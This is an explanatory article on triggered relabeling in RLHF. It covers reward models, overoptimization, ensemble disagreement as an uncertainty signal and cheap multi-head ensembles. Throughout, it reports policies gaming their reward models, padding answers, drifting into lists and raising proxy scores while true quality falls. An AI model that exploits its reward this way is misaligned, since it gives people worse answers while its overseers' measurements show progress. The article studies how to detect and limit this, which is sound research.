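# Asking humans for new preference labels when the reward model is uncertain: triggered relabeling in online and iterated RLHF

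## Why a reward model needs new labels during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons so that it can score any answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. Researchers call the language model under training the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks an action (here, an answer) in each situation (here, a prompt).

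In RLHF, raters usually label answers that the policy gave before reinforcement learning began. Training then changes the policy's answers, and the reward model has to score text unlike anything the raters judged. Its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Triggered relabeling, one proposed remedy, sends the answers on which the reward model is uncertain to human raters during training and refits the reward model on the new labels.

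### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that RLHF relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. This choice is one preference label, which records which answer the user preferred but not how strongly or why.

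To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that a person prefers A. That probability rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 95% if it leads by three. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the model's weights to make the collected labels as probable as possible under the formula.

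The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers. The simple form also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues count this among the method's main statistical problems, since raters differ in expertise, attention and values.

In the next step the training algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small restricted steps, looks for the policy π that maximizes

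average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and the KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from the starting policy's. The weight τ sets the price of moving. For a single answer the penalty is easy to see: if the trained policy is ten times as likely to produce it as the starting policy was, the answer loses about 2.3τ from its score. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer that raters actually judged.

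Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), do not use a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward of an answer equals τ times the logarithm of that same probability ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO uses this relationship to fit the policy directly to the preference labels. Several recent experiments on choosing what to label run DPO online, with fresh answers and labels at each step.

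### Overoptimization

If a policy is trained against a fixed reward model for long enough, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls, which is called overoptimization. Practitioners have noticed this for years, but measuring it takes a huge number of human judgments because people must grade the policy repeatedly during training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of these labels and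 kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

Since the gold model can grade every answer, the team could plot two curves over the same run. The proxy's score went up and went on going up. The gold score rose at first, flattened and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold curves fitted two short formulas:

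- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly quality improves at the start, and β sets how sharply the curve later bends down. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance a policy can move before quality starts to fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. But the two optimization methods used up KL divergence at very different rates, so a distance that is safe for one is a poor guide for the other.

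A gold model stands in for human judges, and its labels are less noisy than theirs. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, report that human annotators typically agree with one another 60–75% of the time. They repeated the setup with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, deliberately flipping a quarter of the labels, and the gold score still rose and then fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern for methods such as DPO, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

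Well-behaved random noise in the proxy can explain why the gold score ends up lower than the proxy predicts, but not why it falls. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus noise, then picking high scorers means picking some answers that score high only because of the noise. Gao and colleagues showed that when the noise is well-behaved, the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, only more slowly.

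Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and the coefficient β, to a change in the answers the policy writes. Suppose that, among the answers raters labeled, the longer one was nearly always better. The reward model learns to favor length, which works on those answers. Training then pushes the policy toward longer answers, past the point where length helps, and the reward model keeps rewarding the added length. Gao and colleagues inferred this explanation from the curves and did not isolate it by experiment, but it fits their observation elsewhere that optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

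If the explanation is right, the reward model needs labels on the answers the policy gives now. There are two cheaper things to try first, one of which is a stronger KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty acted like early stopping. It held the policy back, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no higher than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues, using a single reward model and noisy labels, had to raise the penalty weight to 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this markedly lowered the final score.

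Another option is to collect more labels before training starts. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They fitted proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach with each. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Across the range they tested, M increases five-hundredfold but the square root of log M increases by only about 40%. The slowness of the growth is more certain than its exact form. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, while growth in proportion to M explained 57%.

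Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where rewards follow a bell curve. The limit is proportional to the square root of the allowed KL divergence or of roughly log M, whichever is smaller, so the practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow only as fast as log M. Both the theorem and the experiment concern pairs picked in advance without regard to their rewards, and the experiment drew every pair from the starting policy's answers. Neither covers labels gathered during training on answers the reward model is unsure of, and the paper lists adaptive collection as future work. The slow growth is a good reason to try choosing labels this way, but there is no evidence here yet that it gives larger gains.

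### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain in two ways that call for opposite responses. One is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The reward model in the length example was fitted to answers of a few paragraphs, so it would be uncertain about a ten-page answer because no rater had judged one. A modest number of labels on very long answers would show whether people want them and reduce the uncertainty.

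Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves. If a prompt asks for a quick vegetarian dinner and the responses are two good recipes, one for lentil soup and one for chili, half the raters might pick the soup. Another thousand raters would split the same way, and their labels wouldn't help the reward model predict the next rater's choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, even after screening, and that the researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed at about the same rate. When Aouad and colleagues simulated labels by drawing them at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, a third of the 300,000 labels contradicted the gold ranking.

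Some of that disagreement is systematic because raters have different values. A reward model that gives one score for everybody can only treat these differences as noise.

A single reward model's prediction does not separate the two conditions. Suppose two reward models are fitted separately to the same labels. For the recipes, both predict a 50% chance that a rater picks the soup. For the ten-page answer against a short one, the first model predicts 95% and the second 5%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the models disagree only about the long answer, and that disagreement is usually a sign of missing data. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that one popular selection rule, which picks the pairs with the highest average entropy (those whose predicted outcome is closest to a coin toss), tracks aleatoric uncertainty and so sends raters the questions that are hardest for them to answer.

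### The loop

Kaufmann and colleagues simplify RLHF to two alternating phases, fitting the reward model and training the policy. Triggered relabeling adds a check between them.

1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, several times each. In AERO, an online training method from Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, it writes twenty answers per prompt.
2. The reward model scores the answers, and these scores drive the policy's training.
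3. A separate calculation estimates how uncertain each score or predicted choice is, for instance from the spread among several reward models.
4. A query rule selects pairs of answers, and those that meet the condition for asking, the trigger, enter a queue. Raters work through the queue and return their choices.
5. Developers add the new labels to the old ones and refit the reward model. Because scores have no fixed zero, they cannot compare scores from before and after the refit without lining them up first. Gao and colleagues did this across their proxies by setting the starting policy's average score to zero.
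6. Policy training resumes against the refitted reward model. The answers drift again, and the next batch of prompts begins the process anew.

Iterated RLHF updates the reward model and then the policy in separate rounds, each with a sizable set of labels. Online RLHF makes small updates to both after every batch of labels. In both cases the policy is trained against a reward model that keeps changing, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as a separate difficulty. But Gao and colleagues calculated that moving the policy the same distance over more rounds should reduce the decline in true reward, assuming each round follows the same curve.

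### Three decisions inside the loop

Step 4 involves a choice that discussions of "active" label collection often omit, and the return to training involves another. Someone building the loop has to decide which pair to ask about, whether to ask at all, and whether to pause training until the answer arrives.

Most published methods decide only which pair to ask about. The original deep-learning version of RLHF, from 2017, kept several reward models and sent people the comparisons on which the models disagreed most, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025). *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares a range of rules for picking response pairs, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats the task as a search for the most informative pairs to query. Liu and colleagues also consider which rater to ask. All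 of this work assumes that new labels will be requested. In the online DPO experiment in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for example, the random rule and the uncertainty-based rule both get the same number of labels at every iteration, and would get them even if the reward model were reliable on every answer in the batch.

Deciding whether to ask for a label requires a threshold, a level of uncertainty below which no person sees the pair. Ranking pairs by uncertainty isn't enough, because some pair always ranks highest. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls existing approaches impractical because they need a human answer at every round. AERO is an exception. It sorts the prompts in each batch by how much its reward models disagree, asks for outside labels only on the high-disagreement group, and lets the reward models label the rest. Singhal and colleagues contrast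 this with earlier online methods, which they say typically spread queries evenly over prompts.

Whether to pause training while waiting for new labels is the least studied decision. Kaufmann and colleagues survey only methods in which the learning system never waits for a person, sensibly reasoning that waiting slows everything down. But without a pause, the policy keeps training, possibly for many steps, against a reward model already flagged as unreliable on the answers being labeled. By the time the labels come back, the policy may be producing different answers. Pausing avoids this but leaves expensive hardware idle.

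The experiments provide little evidence about the delay in getting human labels, because most of their labels don't come from people. The outside labels in AERO come from a reward model, those in *Random Is Hard to Beat* from an automated judge, and those in the overoptimization studies from a gold model. These models produce labels almost instantly, so a researcher can pause training for every label without a noticeable delay.

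## Ensemble disagreement as a warning of overoptimization

Researchers usually estimate how uncertain a reward model is about an answer by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how far apart their scores are, called their disagreement. If disagreement rises as the policy drifts away from the answers raters judged, developers could treat the rise as a warning and ask for new labels before quality drops. Several experiments show that disagreement does rise, but they provide much less evidence about whether it rises in time, or on the answers that matter.

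### Building an ensemble

Developers usually start every member from the same pretrained language model, because pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues trained five members with the same labels and settings and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, varied the data as well. For each member, they chose at random, with equal odds, whether to skip each labeled pair or train on it with double weight. Coste and colleagues decided against this because training on fewer labels makes each member a worse reward model.

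Iterated RLHF trains a new reward model in every round, so it produces an ensemble as a by-product. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) combines the models from all rounds so far by taking the average or minimum of their scores. The older models in such an ensemble were not trained on the policy's recent answers, so some of the disagreement may simply reflect outdated training data.

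Ensemble members trained on the same labels can still disagree, because many settings of a network's weights fit those labels almost equally well. Which one training finds depends on chance factors such as the random seed. Suppose that in the labeled data the more detailed answers were also the longer ones. One member might learn to reward detail and another length, and both would predict the raters' choices correctly. They would disagree about a ten-page answer padded with repetition, because it is long without being detailed.

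Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out summaries similar to the training data, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when the models were used to choose the best of 16 new summaries, two models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, but they also overrated the summaries the others chose. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model therefore has less variety than its number of members suggests.

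### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compare three ways to turn the members' scores R₁ to R_k into one reward for training:

- mean: the average of R₁ to R_k
- worst case: the lowest of R₁ to R_k
- variance-penalized: the average minus λ × the variance of R₁ to R_k

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. Here are five members scoring two answers to the same prompt, with λ = 0.5:

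| Answer | Member scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.5, 1.0, 4.2, 0.8, 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.856 | 1.57 |

B's mean score is half a point higher than A's. But three members rate B well above A and two rate it well below, and the penalty for that disagreement lowers B's score by 0.93 points, so A wins. A also wins under the worst-case rule. With the penalty, A ranks first for any λ above about 0.27, so this choice doesn't depend on a finely tuned weight.

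The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one expression:

effective reward = −β × log(average of e^(−Rᵢ/β))

This expression approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score as β shrinks toward zero. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. The five scores for answer B are far from a bell curve, and at β = 1 the full expression gives 1.70, while the variance formula gives 1.57. The gap widens with heavier penalties. At λ = 1, the variance-penalized score of B is 0.64, which is lower than any member's score, and Hahami and colleagues point out that the ensemble cannot justify a reward below its minimum.

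A small ensemble also measures variance badly. Hahami and colleagues estimate that a variance computed from five members has a relative error of about 71%. At this size, even dividing by four instead of five, the standard correction for small samples, lowers B from 1.57 to 1.34. If a developer sends an answer to raters whenever its variance exceeds a fixed threshold, many answers near the threshold will fall on the wrong side by chance.

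### Ensembles as a brake on overoptimization

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules as training rewards, with no new labels during training. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in the main runs each of the five reward models had 44 million. They sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt for best-of-n and ran PPO for 3,000 steps. They ran everything once with clean labels and once with the noisy ones.

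With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles beat the average single member's final gold score by up to about 30% on clean labels and 75% on noisy ones. Overoptimization did not occur with the worst-case or variance-penalized rules, but it did with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Averaging offers little protection when one member badly overrates an answer, because the error still raises the average.

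Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without visibly reducing quality, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2. For an answer that training has made ten times as likely, the weaker penalty subtracts 0.023 points and the stronger one 0.46, which is enough to cancel many real improvements. Ensembles of four members did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

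Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion, using human preference labels instead of a gold model's and training their policies roughly to convergence. Ensembles still improved best-of-n selection on summarization. According to a larger reward model, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five separate pretraining runs. Under reinforcement learning, however, the larger model's score fell while the training reward rose for many of the ensembles that shared a pretraining run, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Ensembles with separate pretraining runs rarely showed this decline.

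The evidence for the cautious rules over the plain mean is also weaker outside Coste and colleagues' setup. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules, with the mean at or near the top. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had five automated judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and the plain mean for 10.0%, a difference well within chance. This result doesn't support the cautious rules, but the test is weak because the small model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right.

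### Does disagreement rise before quality falls?

A reward rule can limit overoptimization without anyone looking at the ensemble's disagreement. But to serve as a warning, the disagreement should rise on the answers where the reward model is wrong, before overoptimization does damage.

There is good evidence that ensemble disagreement rises during policy training. Coste and colleagues found that when PPO trained the policy against the plain mean of the ensemble's rewards, the variance among members nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank five answers to each prompt at regular points in training. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

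Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks reward model error. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, then trained ensembles on artificial labels drawn from those probabilities. This let them calculate each ensemble's exact error on every pair and compare it with the variance of the members' predictions. The best rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean that sorting pairs by disagreement also sorts them perfectly by error. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in the error ranking. Larger models and more ensemble members helped modestly.

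Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members, which all started from the same pretrained model, were too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of pretraining runs supports this, though it did not remeasure the correlation between disagreement and error. In Gleave and Irving's study, choosing comparisons to label by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. However, the members' average prediction was well calibrated, in that summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. So an ensemble can be well calibrated overall even when its disagreement is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

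A correlation of 0.36 on a fixed set of summaries doesn't show what happens during training, which pushes the policy toward answers with inflated scores. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three strengths of the pull toward the starting policy. They then trained each version further against the average of three reward models and tracked how many math problems it could solve. From the weakest pull to the strongest, average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, and the accumulated gap between reward and accuracy rose from 31 to 43 to 146.

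This is thin support for a warning signal. Three runs fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues describe the correlation between disagreement and the gap within each run only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", and they don't report whether disagreement or the gap moved first. Their measure of the gap also divides each reward by its starting value, so a starting value near zero can make the gap enormous, and in one run it reaches minus three million. The gap is negative for most of training. By their own definition, this means that the proxy reward rose less than accuracy did, but they interpret it as a sign that the proxy was overestimating.

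Coste and colleagues had curves for both variance and gold score, but neither they nor Eisenstein and colleagues compared the timing of the two. A proper test would record, over many runs, the step at which disagreement crosses a threshold chosen in advance and the step at which the gold score peaks. It would need to include runs in which the gold score never falls, because disagreement that rises in every run can't distinguish those runs from the ones that decline. Choosing the threshold is also difficult. In Coste and colleagues' runs, variance was already much higher at the start when the labels were noisy, so a threshold suited to clean labels might trigger requests for new labels from the first step.

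### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the members make. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such mistakes by reading answers from policies trained against their most varied ensembles, whose members came from separate pretraining runs. They found five habits that both the ensembles and their members had encouraged.

In the dialogue task, about half the answers became lists. Only about 8% of answers in the human data had that format, and it was no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the source, although raters had only slightly favored longer summaries and more copying. When the researchers trained a summarizer for factual accuracy instead, its summaries became short and dropped specific numbers, which helped it avoid errors but made the summaries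 poor.

The list habit is the most troubling of these for anyone relying on disagreement. Raters had shown no preference for lists, so the ensemble members did not learn the habit directly from the labels, and pretraining the members separately didn't prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the border between good and bad, but that training can push the policy far beyond that border, into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

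Afrin and Shihab put the problem into a formula. Split each member's error on an answer into a part that all members share, with variance C, and a part that is its own, with variance U. For J members,

- variance of the error in the average score = C + U/J
- expected disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

The shared part C appears only in the first line. If five members have a large shared error (C = 1) and small individual ones (U = 0.1), the error of their average has a variance of 1.02 and their expected disagreement is 0.08. If they have no shared error and large individual ones (U = 2), the average is much more accurate, with an error variance of 0.4, but the expected disagreement is 1.6, twenty times as high. A developer who sends the answers with the most disagreement to raters would therefore label answers in the second case and not the first.

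More careful statistics on the scores can't reveal an error that all the members share. If all five members give a list-formatted answer a score of 3, people might also rate it 3, or they might rate it 1, which would make every member's score two points too high. The members' scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version and conclude that detecting shared error takes some outside evidence of quality. A human label is such evidence, but triggered relabeling only obtains one where the members disagree. To catch shared errors, developers would also have to collect some labels for answers on which the members agree.

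It is hard to measure how much of the error is shared in practice. Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging a panel of four judges reduced error about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones. But they measured error against another automated judge, and they show that if that judge makes independent mistakes, those mistakes look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. The true figure could therefore be higher than one and a half, or lower if the outside judge makes the same mistakes as the panel.

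Eisenstein and colleagues encountered that second possibility. Their larger reward model was trained on the same human labels as the ensembles it was grading. When they graded the same policies with a language model that had not been trained on those labels, they found more overoptimization.

### Alarms about harmless answers

The ensemble can also fail in the opposite way, by disagreeing about good answers. For example, a policy might start to put comparisons into tables, which were rare in its training data. With few labels showing how to score tables, the members' scores diverge, and the answers go to raters who find nothing wrong with them. Members' errors that cancel in the average, as in the U = 2 example above, cause the same kind of false alarm.

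Some false alarms occur because scores have no fixed zero, so each member's scores can be shifted by a different constant for every prompt. If the first member added 3 to every score for the prompt above, its score for answer A would be 5.0 instead of 2.0. The variance for A would rise from 0.004 to 1.44, even though the members' predicted preferences between A and B had not changed. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each labeled pair's scores toward zero. Gleave and Irving avoided it by measuring the spread of predicted choices instead of scores. In the example, the five members give B an 82%, 25%, 91%, 23% and 73% chance of beating A, and adding a constant to all of a member's scores does not change these numbers.

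Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of novelty. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation across reward models to detect answers unlike the training data, a common approach in other areas of machine learning. In Sahoo and colleagues' three runs, however, the policies whose answers were closest to the reward model's training data, judging by its internal representations, produced the most disagreement. Three runs are too few to overturn the general pattern, but a developer who wants to know whether an answer is unfamiliar should probably measure that separately.

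A false alarm uses a label on an answer that turns out to be fine, though the label still gives the reward model new training information if the answer was new. When the ensemble misses an error that its members share, it triggers no relabeling, and the policy continues to exploit the error.

### Penalizing uncertain answers or asking about them

Disagreement can be a reason to avoid an answer or to learn more about it, and these two uses conflict. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward to keep the policy away from answers that the reward model can't score with confidence. If the penalty works, the policy stops writing those answers, so raters never see them.

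The worked example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the starting policy always answers A or B, with equal probability, and training reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with a penalty weight of 0.1. A policy trained on the plain mean then gives B 99% of the time, while one trained on the variance-penalized score gives B about once in 72 answers. If the three members that scored B higher were right, the penalized policy mostly gives the worse answer and rarely produces the B answers whose labels could correct the mistake.

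Coste and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained against the mean reward, but only about 20% when it trained against a variance-penalized reward with λ = 0.1. A rule that triggers relabeling once the average variance has doubled would have done so in the first run but not in the second. The penalized policies also scored better on the gold model, so the smaller growth in variance partly reflects less overoptimization. But variance stays low in a penalized run whether the answers the policy avoids are bad or excellent.

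Hahami and colleagues show that theory alone does not determine whether uncertainty should raise or lower the reward. Their formula has a cautious version, in which uncertainty lowers the score, and an optimistic version, in which uncertainty raises it. The cautious version assumes that an adversary picks the worst plausible reward, within limits. The optimistic version averages over the plausible rewards, giving extra weight to the chance that an answer is very good. At β = 1, answer A gets about 2.0 under either version, while B gets 1.70 under the cautious one and 3.22 under the optimistic one.

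An optimistic reward would steer the policy toward the answers that most need labels. This makes sense only if the labels arrive quickly. Otherwise, the policy would overoptimize faster, because the answers on which ensemble members disagree include those that one faulty member greatly overrates.

Whether to request new labels also depends on the source of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward both when reward models disagree and when human raters do. This is reasonable during optimization, since a policy should not be optimized hard against a reward that people dispute. Using the same rule to request labels would be wasteful, because disagreement among raters is largely aleatoric, so more labels would do little to reduce it.

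Developers could try to have both by using one score to train the policy and another to choose what raters see. The policy already writes several answers per prompt, and developers can check all of them for disagreement before the penalty takes effect. Even at one B in 72 answers, the penalized policy in the example would produce at least one B for about a quarter of prompts if it wrote twenty answers to each, as AERO's does. At the start of training, nearly every batch of twenty would contain one, so the best time to ask raters is early.

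If raters then confirm that B is good, refitting should bring the members' scores closer together. If their scores for B settled between 2.3 and 2.7, the variance would fall to about 0.02 and the penalized score would rise to 2.49, comfortably above A's. The penalty would shrink without manual adjustment, and the policy could return to an answer it had abandoned. Whether this happens in practice is an open question. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout training and left the effect of periodically retraining ensembles on fresh human labels to future work.

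## Estimating uncertainty cheaply in large reward models

Coste and colleagues could use ensembles of five reward models because each model in their main runs had only 44 million parameters. Recent experiments use reward models with several billion parameters, and storing, training and running five of those takes a lot of memory and compute. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get a spread of scores from little more than a single model. Most of these methods vary only a small part of the model, so they miss any uncertainty in the part they hold fixed.

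### What separate copies cost

The reward model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) is built on a language model with 9 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision for running a model, one copy takes 18 gigabytes of memory, an ensemble of five takes 90 and an ensemble of a hundred takes 1,800. Training takes more memory because the usual optimizer stores two running averages for each parameter, in addition to the parameter and its gradient. At four bytes for each of these four values, one copy needs 144 gigabytes and five need 720, not counting the intermediate results of the computation. Training the five members one at a time saves memory but takes five times as long, and an online loop has to update them after every batch of labels.

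Scoring also takes more computation as the number of copies grows. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, so scoring a 500-token answer takes about 9 trillion operations with one 9-billion-parameter reward model and 45 trillion with five. The loop needs an uncertainty estimate for every candidate answer, including those no rater will see. If the policy writes twenty answers per prompt, as AERO's does, five reward models make a hundred passes per prompt.

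### Many heads on one backbone

A reward model consists of a backbone and a head. The backbone is a pretrained language model that turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers. The head is a much smaller network that turns the embedding into a score. Nearly all the parameters are in the backbone, so the ensemble that takes the least compute shares one backbone and trains many heads.

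*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a frozen 4-billion-parameter backbone with 20 heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. The average of the heads' outputs is the reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. The backbone processes each answer once, and the heads need only the embedding of its last token, so extra heads add very little computation. The paper estimates that the whole loop of scoring, selecting and refitting took 32 GPU-hours on a dataset of about 60,000 prompts. Generating the candidate answers took 600 GPU-hours, and having an AI judge score all of them in advance took another 600.

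Heads trained on the same embeddings and labels tend to converge on the same function, and their disagreement then no longer measures uncertainty. To counter this, the team added a penalty that pulls each head toward its own random starting weights, and weakened it as labels accumulated. They also used Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty to keep the heads' scores from drifting apart by arbitrary constants.

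Asghari and colleagues used a different method, fixed prior networks. Their reward model has one main head and 100 ensemble members. Each member consists of a trainable head and a smaller prior network whose random weights never change. The score from member k is

main head + trainable head k + prior network k

The result is called an epistemic neural network because it takes an index as an extra input. Index 0 returns the main head's score, and indexes 1 to 100 return the ensemble members' scores.

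The priors make the members differ where there are no labels. Suppose one member's prior adds 0.8 points to very long answers, and another's subtracts 0.6. If raters have judged many long answers, training adjusts the two trainable heads until each member's total score fits the labels, which cancels the random contributions. If raters have judged none, training does little to cancel them, and the members stay about 1.4 points apart. In practice, what the heads learn from short answers also affects their scores for long ones, so the cancellation never follows this pattern exactly.

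After each batch of 64 labels, Asghari and colleagues update the backbone and main head together. They then freeze the backbone and update each trainable head separately. Because the backbone keeps learning, an answer's embedding shifts during the run, which also changes the output of the fixed priors. Disagreement about an answer can therefore change even if no one labels a similar one.

Asghari and colleagues put the added parameters at well under 5%. The layer widths they report give about 575 million parameters, or 6%, if the embedding has 3,584 numbers, as in the public Gemma 2 model of this size. Either way, the hundred members take around one gigabyte instead of 1,800. If the heads process only one embedding per answer, they add about 0.01% to the computation needed to score a 500-token answer.

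Using 100 members also reduces the measurement noise described earlier. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the relative error of the variance falls from 71% with five members to 32% with 20 and 14% with 100, which makes a threshold on the variance more reliable.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of disagreement is informative. They trained 10 heads on a frozen backbone from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, using 40,000 simulated labels. The heads predicted individual labels about as well as a single model with no uncertainty estimate, but were much better at predicting several labels together.

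Joint prediction separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose half the heads give a long answer a 90% chance of beating a short one and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, the same as for a model that predicts raters will split evenly. For two such pairs, the heads give the long answer a 41% chance of winning both (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01), while the even-split model gives it 25%. If raters consistently prefer long answers, or consistently prefer short ones, the heads' forecast is better. Dwaracherla and colleagues call their result a sanity check, which seems right, since an average over a test set doesn't show that the heads disagree on the particular answers whose scores are wrong.

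The size of the disagreement also depends on hyperparameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* searched over the rate at which the anchoring penalty fades and the factor that multiplies the standard deviation. The best values depended on the query rule and on whether the dataset was meant for training a policy or a reward model. A threshold that works for one configuration may therefore trigger far too many or too few label requests in another.

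### What the heads cannot disagree about

Each head receives only the backbone's embedding of an answer. If two answers have the same embedding, each head scores them equally and predicts a 50% chance that each is the better one. The disagreement between heads is therefore zero, no matter how many there are. Prior networks don't help, because they receive the same embedding.

Suppose two answers to a question about a drug are identical except that one gives the dose as 5 milligrams and the other as 50. A pharmacist would see a dangerous error, but if the embedding mostly captures topic, tone and length, the two embeddings will be nearly equal. If they are 0.01 apart and no head's score can change by more than two points per unit of distance, each head's scores for the two answers differ by at most 0.02. Every head then puts the chance of either answer winning between 49.5% and 50.5%, so a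 rule that looks for disagreement between heads would rank this pair near the bottom for relabeling.

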